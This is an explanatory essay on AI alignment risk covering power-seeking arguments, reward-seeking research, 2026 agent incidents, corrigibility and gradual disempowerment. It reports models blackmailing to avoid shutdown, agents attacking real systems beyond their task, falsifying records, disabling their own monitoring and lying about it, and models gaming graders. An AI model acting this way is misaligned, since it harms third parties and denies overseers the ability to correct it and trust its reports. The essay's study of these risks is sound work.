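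Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with ten exits, each leading to a place where it will stay forever. If each final state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the formula gives a power of n/(n + 1) with n final states to choose from, which is 0.5 for shutdown and 0.91 for the room. For a patient agent, shutting down is the best choice for only about one goal in 11.

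The general theorem applies to any beliefs about the agent's goal, not just random rewards. Swapping the rewards between states in every possible way produces different versions of those beliefs. If one choice leaves open a copy of all the options that another does, and no third choice leads to the same places, then at least as many versions favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Shutdown leaves only one option, so it is usually not the favoured choice. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

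Thorstad's best objection is that we can learn little about an agent's actual goals by counting possible ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we added blackmail, murder and a hundred other crimes to his options, most ways of reassigning his values among them would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. Since nobody would rely on that result to keep an AI safe, the same method shouldn't be used to show that AI is dangerous.

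That seems right, and it limits what the theorem can show. Counting is informative only to the extent that training leaves a goal open, and the theorem doesn't model training. A simpler reason to expect resistance to shutdown is that developers train AI to finish tasks, and a machine that is off can't finish anything. Willingness to be switched off therefore has to come from some other part of the training. Whether developers can instil it is a practical question that can't be settled by a theorem about shuffled rewards.

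In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives an imaginary agent random desires and asks which choices rationality alone would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the agent's desires unchanged and keeping options open, but no general bias towards gathering resources. As Thorstad reports, Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

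Gallow's result weakens the claim that almost any AI would grab whatever it could. It is less reassuring about shutdown, because people who might switch an AI off or retrain it add chance to its future and threaten both its desires and its options. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that critiques like Gallow's don't remove the safety concern but do change the evidence needed to support it.

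### AI with limited aims

Most tasks have an end. An AI told to book a flight could book it and stop, without needing to take over the world. If most AI systems had goals like this, the argument that having goals leads an AI to seek power would fail in most cases.

A limited aim doesn't guarantee limited effort, however, so the effort needs its own limit. If the AI maximises the probability that the flight is booked, it can always take one more precaution. It could check the booking again, buy a second ticket, or make sure that nobody interferes with the airline's computers, and each would raise its chance of success, from 99.9 per cent to 99.99 and beyond.

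Cross and colleagues recommend a design called a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the actions a trusted source might take, instead of taking the best action it can find. This makes a disaster at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the trusted source were choosing. If that source is a careful person who would cause one disaster in a million decisions, the quantiliser would cause at most one in 10,000. Even with this guarantee, 10,000 such decisions could carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

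Marklund and colleagues prove a related result they call Goldilocks' law. Even when people can convey only a little about what they want, there is usually some proxy that, if optimised to a limited degree, leaves them better off than they would be without the AI. Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they keep a model close to an earlier version or stop training early.

Limited optimisation is the most convincing technical answer to the whole argument, but it makes AI less useful. People want superintelligent AI because it might find a cure that no human would think of, and an AI that stays close to what humans would do is less likely to find one. Each developer therefore has a reason to loosen the limits a little more than its rivals.

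### Would other powers stop it?

An AI that wanted more power would have to take it from others, and governments, companies and other AI systems could all resist. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney says the claim may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Many strong rivals would thus make an AI less likely to succeed in taking power, and perhaps less likely to try.

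The protection this offers depends on who the rivals are. If they are copies of the same model, or were trained in much the same way, they may all have the same flaw. And rivals that keep each other in check don't necessarily protect anyone else. European empires competed for centuries, but their rivalry did little to protect the people they colonised. A balance of power would protect humanity only if some of the powerful parties cared about humans, or if humans were still powerful themselves.

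### What it takes to reach the scale of civilisation

Most proxy failures stay small because somebody notices and changes the proxy. Hanoi's officials stopped paying for rats. For a misspecified goal to cost humanity its future, several things have to be true together:

1. The goal leaves out or badly undervalues something people can't do without, and nothing stops that thing from falling to a disastrously low level.
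2. The optimiser controls enough of the world to push it that low.
3. It keeps optimising long after the gains have turned into losses, instead of stopping when the job is done well enough.
4. People notice too late, or can't switch it off or change its goal when they do.
5. No other power can stop it, or none that can cares to.
6. The damage is permanent.

Preventing any one of these would avoid this particular catastrophe, so people have several chances to stop it. But the chances aren't independent. A more capable optimiser would control more of the world, hide its failures better, resist correction more effectively and have fewer serious rivals, so several safeguards could fail at once for the same reason.

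## Do AI systems pursue the goals they are given, and can training make them?

Modern AI systems learn goals through training rather than having them programmed in directly. Developers first train a system to predict enormous amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another AI or a program that checks whether code works. Developers choose how attempts are scored, but they can find out which goal the system has learned only by testing it.

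Training can teach an AI system the wrong goal even if every score is correct. In a 2022 experiment, an agent in a video game earned its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Getting the coin and going right had always earned the same score, so nothing in training favoured the goal the designers intended. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, rather than the designers' intentions, drove what the agents pursued.

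### Pleasing the grader

A language model can also learn to pursue the score itself, because it can reason about who is grading its work. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and then does it, from reward-hacking, in which it scores well by doing something the designers didn't intend. A model that writes honest code only because it expects the grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and nobody watching it would notice anything wrong.

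Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect this. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts from a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

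gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

where R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents need two authorities in conflict because a well-meaning model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing, and go along for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, all from a training run without safety training. They first set f to something trivial, such as using double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. They then tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by breaking that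 promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded results roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it might have scored well on an ordinary honesty test.

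This is strong evidence about one training run but much weaker evidence about AI in general. The tasks were short, the growth was uneven across the tests, and o3 is an old model by late-2026 standards. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. A null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. One sided with the grader far more than the original model had, with the average gap rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

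Newer models show signs of the same tendency. According to Anthropic's own safety reports, cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signatures of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting its behaviour.

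### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

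The attack began because the test unintentionally included impossible tasks, and agents stuck on them started looking for another way to get a passing score. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI had never put that check in place. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected research into cheating to be useful to everyone and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had already been communicating for some hours, more than 90 per cent soon took part. At least one called the attack malicious and refused. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of the agents'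 own actions, all of them small trials. Where METR could explain the tampering, it was meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

The incident fits reward-seeking well but cannot confirm it, because METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. It does show that a model can understand perfectly well what people want and still not do it.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, including a June case in which an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

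Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected them to the internet by mistake. This makes the cases look more innocent at first. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

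To check how far the mistake excused the models' behaviour, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop.

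In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Such disclosures show that these failures happen outside experiments designed to provoke them, but not how often, because companies publish the failures they find and say little about uneventful runs.

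### Teaching reasons

The best evidence that training can instil better goals comes from an experiment on blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learned that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave this way. It initially made a harmful choice in 22 per cent of runs across three such tests.

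Researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in a similar dilemma, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1 per cent.

A different set of examples, in which a user rather than the AI faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of harmful behaviour went back up to 19 per cent.

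How well a lesson carries over to new situations matters more than the score on any one test. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but not the results of a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues call that risky because it hides a problem without fixing it. The advice training improved the audit results too. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories didn't focus on blackmail. Gains from such documents also survived later reinforcement learning, at least when it targeted harmlessness.

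Other researchers have similar results with similar gaps. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic situations from health, science and education, and the models improved broadly on other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced this on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was too poor for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Anthropic has had AI agents devise fixes for ten alignment failures and calls the results early positive signals, but it didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks.

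Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be reconciled with *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing methods that had worked surprisingly well, picked from many attempts, while Lindsey was describing the usual result. If so, developers can find training that carries over to new contexts, but they can't yet assume that a given piece of training will.

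In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes testing several common remedies for misalignment, including mixing in good data and corrective training, and warns that they may hide the misalignment rather than remove it.

### Why variety cuts both ways

Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied safety training. Adding different instructions and unused software tools to ordinary harmlessness exercises made Claude improve faster on the dilemmas. Theory suggests that variety can also have a drawback.

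Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a model can pass each of 60 tasks either through a habit that works only in that task or by reasoning about the grader, which works in all of them. Each habit starts with a thousand times the weight of grader-reasoning. A round of training on one task multiplies the weight of that task's habit by 1.5, leaves the other habits unchanged, and multiplies the weight of grader-reasoning by 1.2 across all tasks. After 60 rounds on a single task, that task's habit has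 increased its lead. After one round on each of the 60 tasks, each habit's weight has grown by only 50%, while grader-reasoning has grown about 56,000-fold and has nearly 40 times the weight of any habit.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety of the training by roughly the same factor.

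Doing what the developers intend also works across all tasks, so variety should strengthen it as well as reward-seeking. Which one training favours depends on the tasks where the two lead to different behaviour. Whenever a grader mistakenly rewards something the developers didn't want, reward-seeking scores higher. Doing what the developers intend scores higher only if reward-seekers guess wrongly about the grader or waste effort on guessing. Better graders therefore matter at least as much as more tasks, and they will be hardest to build for work that people can't check.

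### Writing the rules down

Better training still needs a target. The most direct way to supply one is to write down how an AI should behave, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A great advantage of a written target is that outsiders can read it and object. It can also include principles for cases it doesn't list.

A model may learn to recite such a document without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models that knew the constitution better also behaved better, so the text had some effect. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

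Written rules can also outlast the conditions they suit. OpenAI writes its document for at most three months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's choices may carry over by default into far more capable systems. For example, a rule that an assistant should defer to whoever is typing is sensible when the assistant drafts letters, but in a system that runs a power grid it would give control of the grid to anyone with access to the keyboard.

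### Learning from people's choices

An alternative is to let an AI infer values from what people choose. In the usual method, people compare two answers, A and B, and a second model learns a score r for each answer so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Developers then train the AI to produce high-scoring answers. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, so the scores can reflect qualities that a written goal would leave out.

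But the scores record what people approve of, and people can approve of something for the wrong reasons. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it looked to the human judges as if it was grasping the ball. A learned score can also be unreliable in situations that its makers didn't foresee. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select examples of good behaviour in the blackmail dilemmas, training on those examples worked even less well than the first attempt.

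A deeper difficulty is that people make mistakes. A father who loses to his daughter at chess may be a poor player, or he may want her to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing someone's behaviour is not enough to separate what they want from the errors they make in pursuing it, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Somebody has to assume which choices count as mistakes, and those assumptions are value judgements.

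### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. It would then have a reason to ask questions and to accept correction. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed how this could make a machine accept an off switch. Suppose a planned action is worth U to a person, and the machine doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always judges correctly, then

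E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the machine's beliefs. The left side is the value of letting the person decide, so asking is never worse. For example, if the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 6.

The result weakens when people are fallible. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which still beats acting as long as people are wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If the machine learns more and becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and asking 9.5 − 10e, so it will ask only if people are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The more a machine learns about what people want, the less reason it has to listen to them. This is harmless if it has learned correctly,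 but if its initial assumptions excluded the truth, it may become confident about the wrong thing and stop listening when people most need to correct it.

The proposal also describes a machine with explicit beliefs about its objective. Today's leading language models don't have that structure, and nobody knows how to give it to them reliably.

### What people would want if they knew more

People's present wishes may be a poor guide for an AI, even if it interprets them perfectly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where those idealised wishes agree. The aim is to stop one generation from imposing its errors on all later ones.

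However, the idealised wishes may not agree about much. The result could also depend on the order in which the imagined people learn things, or on whom they talk to. Nobody could check the answer, either. If the AI reported that humanity would, on reflection, want something that now seems monstrous, people couldn't tell whether this was moral progress or a fault in the program. Yudkowsky himself later advised against attempting this with a first AI.

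### Letting people correct the machine

Since each of these methods can go wrong, many researchers want corrigibility as a fallback. A corrigible AI lets people change it or switch it off, so they can recover from other mistakes. Nate Soares and colleagues showed in *Corrigibility* (2015) that this is hard to specify. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task. If it gets none for being switched off, it has a reason to protect itself. If it gets 20, it has a reason to provoke its operators into switching it off. If it gets exactly 10, it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to repair a broken off switch.

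Training can bypass this arithmetic by instilling the trait directly, as Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to do. The recent conduct of AI systems is mixed. In October 2026, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. In simulations by Anthropic, models have worked against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague.

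The protection corrigibility offers also depends on who controls the AI. A perfectly corrigible AI army would obey a dictator. An AI with firm values of its own might refuse him, but it might also refuse a legitimate government that was trying to fix a flaw in those values. No design can completely protect against both bad operators and bad values, because the safeguard against bad operators relies on the AI's values being good, and the safeguard against bad values relies on the operators.

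### Whose welfare?

Even a machine that followed its instructions perfectly would need an answer to a question people haven't settled. Suppose it could bring about any of three worlds and measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100.

| World | Population | Welfare | Total (billions) | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 billion | 80 each | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Unequal | 10 billion | 95 for nine in ten, 10 for the rest | 865 | 86.5 | 10 |
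| Crowded | 100 billion | 20 each | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |

Maximising total welfare favours the crowded world, maximising average welfare favours the unequal one, and prioritising the worst-off favours the equal one. Each principle has respectable defenders, and the best world under each is the worst under one of the others.

The disagreement is less pressing in ordinary politics, because all three principles support, for example, a cure for malaria. It becomes serious when somebody can choose how many people will exist and how they will live. A few companies now write the documents that guide the most capable AI systems. An AI that left such choices open would avoid imposing one answer, but it would still need a rule for who gets a vote, including whether future people or digital minds do.

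### From today's systems to much stronger ones

Tests are less informative about a model's goals if the model knows it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Højmark and colleagues found that when they simply described a conflict between user and grader to a model, it sometimes recognised a test and sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. They implanted beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem, but they doubt the method will keep working on models capable enough to notice the implanted beliefs.

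It is also unclear what kind of failure to expect. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that today's incidents come from models with a persistent hidden plan, and thinks current models mostly seek reward. But he says a model with a real long-term goal could look the same from outside, and that this ambiguity will matter more as companies train AI on longer tasks.

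Others expect failures to be a muddle. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calls this the "hot mess" theory, and Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested it in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be divided into bias, which stays the same each time the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. A financial adviser who always recommends his brother's company shows bias, while one who makes a different bad recommendation every day shows variance. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned and acted, and in several settings larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. On this view, stronger AI would cause something like industrial accidents more often than it would pursue a wrong goal to the end.

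That would be good news, because a misspecified goal ends in catastrophe only if the optimiser keeps pursuing it. But the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the theory. Hundreds of agents worked towards one aim for days, divided up the labour, and in some cases risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. But they also quarrelled over shared resources, broke some of their own equipment and, during the period METR studied, never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Groups may also stay consistent because agents correct one another's lapses, which tests on single models would miss.

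None of these systems could have taken decisive power, so no one has yet observed how an AI behaves when it can. An AI that seeks reward has a reason to behave well while people control the reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that at the extreme it might try to seize control of the reward process, and a weaker model's good behaviour is poor evidence that a stronger one wouldn't try, since the weaker model had no chance of succeeding.

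## Could people lose control without any AI seizing it?

People might hand over power to AI one job at a time, even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could end in an existential catastrophe even if each AI did what its owner asked. The dangerous optimiser would then be the whole competitive system of firms, governments and media. Competition steers that system towards profit and national strength. Neither measures whether people are still in charge, so pursuing them could erode human control, just as optimising any proxy can erode the goods it leaves out.

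Competition can cause people to lose control even if nobody changes their mind about using AI. Suppose that 5 of 100 equally large firms let AI make all their decisions and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other 95 keep people in charge and grow by 3 per cent. The five will have half of all sales after about 45 years. If they grow by 20 per cent a year instead, this will take about 19 years.

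### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a shop. They also have influence because institutions can't work without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody pays them to work. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States. If AI took over the work, people might still live well on dividends or benefits, but they could lose their influence over what the economy produces. Suppose their spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold. Their share would fall from 70 to 1.4 per cent, and most production would serve someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative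 disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This gave even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects, and it allowed soldiers to refuse an order to shoot. Oil revenue has made governments less responsive to their citizens in some countries, though not in Norway. AI could supply the revenue, the officials and the police. It could also draft laws so complicated that people would need another AI to follow them.

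The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. This limited harmful ideas, though only weakly, as the twentieth century shows. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, so an idea could flourish while harming every human who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the text ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same character. The harm was slight and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows little about what a culture run by machines would be like.

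### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped serving people, they could not count on the state to step in, because one institution can corrupt another as easily as it can correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public opinion.

Government attempts to prevent one loss of control can also cause another. If a government supports everyone who has lost their job to AI, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If it protects people from manipulative AI by restricting what AI systems may say, it gains power over what citizens believe.

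People could lose control without anyone planning it. A minister might use AI to cut costs, a manager might use it to keep up with a rival, and a lonely person might prefer a chatbot because it is always patient. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that when many agents interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them. There may then be nobody to sue and no single machine to switch off.

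### One supermarket chain

A hypothetical supermarket chain makes a 3 per cent profit on its sales. AI drafts its orders to suppliers, and human buyers approve them. After two years the buyers change one order in a hundred, and their changes usually lose money. The checks add about 2 per cent to costs. When a rival drops its checks and cuts prices by 2 per cent, the chain has to do the same.

The suppliers use AI too, and soon the two sides agree thousands of contracts an hour that nobody reads. The chain stops training junior buyers because the job has no future. When the last experienced buyers retire, nobody at the chain can do the work by hand. The directors still vote on strategy, but AI draws up the options and supplies the figures. It advises them to lobby against a bill that would require human oversight, and they agree because the bill would cost them money.

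Each decision made sense to the people who made it. The directors could still legally switch the system off, but the shelves would be empty within days and the firm would soon be bankrupt. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the same point about whole societies on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that people eventually can't roll the changes back, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, meaning AI systems, don't want them to.

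### Minds that can copy themselves

The worry about competition is older than today's AI. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom asked what would happen if evolution continued among minds that could copy and edit themselves. Humour, love and play would survive only where they helped the minds that had them compete. He imagined uploads (working software copies of human brains) replacing parts of themselves with more efficient modules until the civilisation was technologically advanced but had no conscious beings left in it.

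Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already worked through the economics. Uploads could reproduce cheaply and quickly, so their numbers would rise and their wages would fall, even as total wealth grew. He later explained to Gizmodo how low wages would go. In each type of job,

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of copies) + incentive

where hardware is the cost of running one mind, training is the cost of teaching the first copy the job, and the incentive is whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for it. If hardware costs $500 a year and a million copies share a training bill of $1 million, the wage is about $501 plus the incentive, too little for a human to live on.

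Even when the economy grows fast, output per copy falls if the copies multiply faster than output. If output doubled every year, far faster than any economy has ever grown, while the number of copies doubled every month, output per copy would fall to about 1/2,000 of its starting level within a year.

| Months | Output | Copies | Output per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 8 | 0.15 |
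| 6 | 1.41 | 64 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |

Copies that began with a thousand times what they needed to survive would reach bare subsistence in under 11 months. After that, their number could grow only as fast as output. Human populations have mostly avoided this trap since the industrial revolution because they rarely double in less than 20 years, while an economy growing 4 per cent a year doubles in 18.

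Elections would have a similar problem if every copy had a vote. A thousand digital citizens who doubled their number each month would outnumber 50 million human voters within 16 months.

Humans who owned property might still do well. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he and Hanson almost completely agreed that humans would stay well above subsistence, while vast numbers of intelligent machines would earn only enough to cover their upkeep. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about human wages, and expects land and energy to be the final limits because investment can't create more of them. Hanson suggested taxing copies to compensate the losers, though he noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy's income were counted separately.

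Today's AI systems are easy to copy, but companies, not the systems, decide when to make copies. They stop when another copy wouldn't pay for itself. Even this limited copying is enough to push down the pay of people who do the same work. The copies' own poverty matters only if they can be badly off, and nobody knows whether they can.

Rising wages may also be a misleading early sign. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise at first but can fall once computers do most jobs. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages also rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who wait for their pay to fall before acting could act very late.

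### Getting what we measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that trial and error makes AI very good at pursuing easily measured proxies, such as reducing reported crime, but less good at goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. People would correct the worst proxies for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Investors would own ever more valuable companies, while advisers persuaded them that their money was having an effect. Competition would discourage countries from slowing down, because any that did would fall behind economically and militarily.

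In the second half of Christiano's essay, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while doing so gains them more influence. Then, during a war or some other crisis that people couldn't recover from, many stop cooperating at once. Even without a crisis, generals might give an order one day and find that nothing happens. This scenario does require AI that seeks power, so gradual disempowerment could make a takeover possible as well as happen without one.

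### What groups of AI agents do

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers running the same model. Each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

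With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the lone agent's. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model performs alone, or on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

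Agents in the sepsis teams tested the finished program less often, and they were less likely to fix it when they noticed it was failing patients. In a statistical analysis, these lapses accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news task. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with the power to change anything, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

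Those agents had a common goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a single agent acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the paper's four settings.

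| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent each, able to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group meals and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger groups made agents more passive. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Some other models did too much, and several times a night shut down or shrank their neighbours' jobs without asking.

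Simple rules helped a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, finish the booking before ending the call and act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95 per cent, higher than that of the single agent working without those rules. For group bookings, the most effective fix was software that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages.

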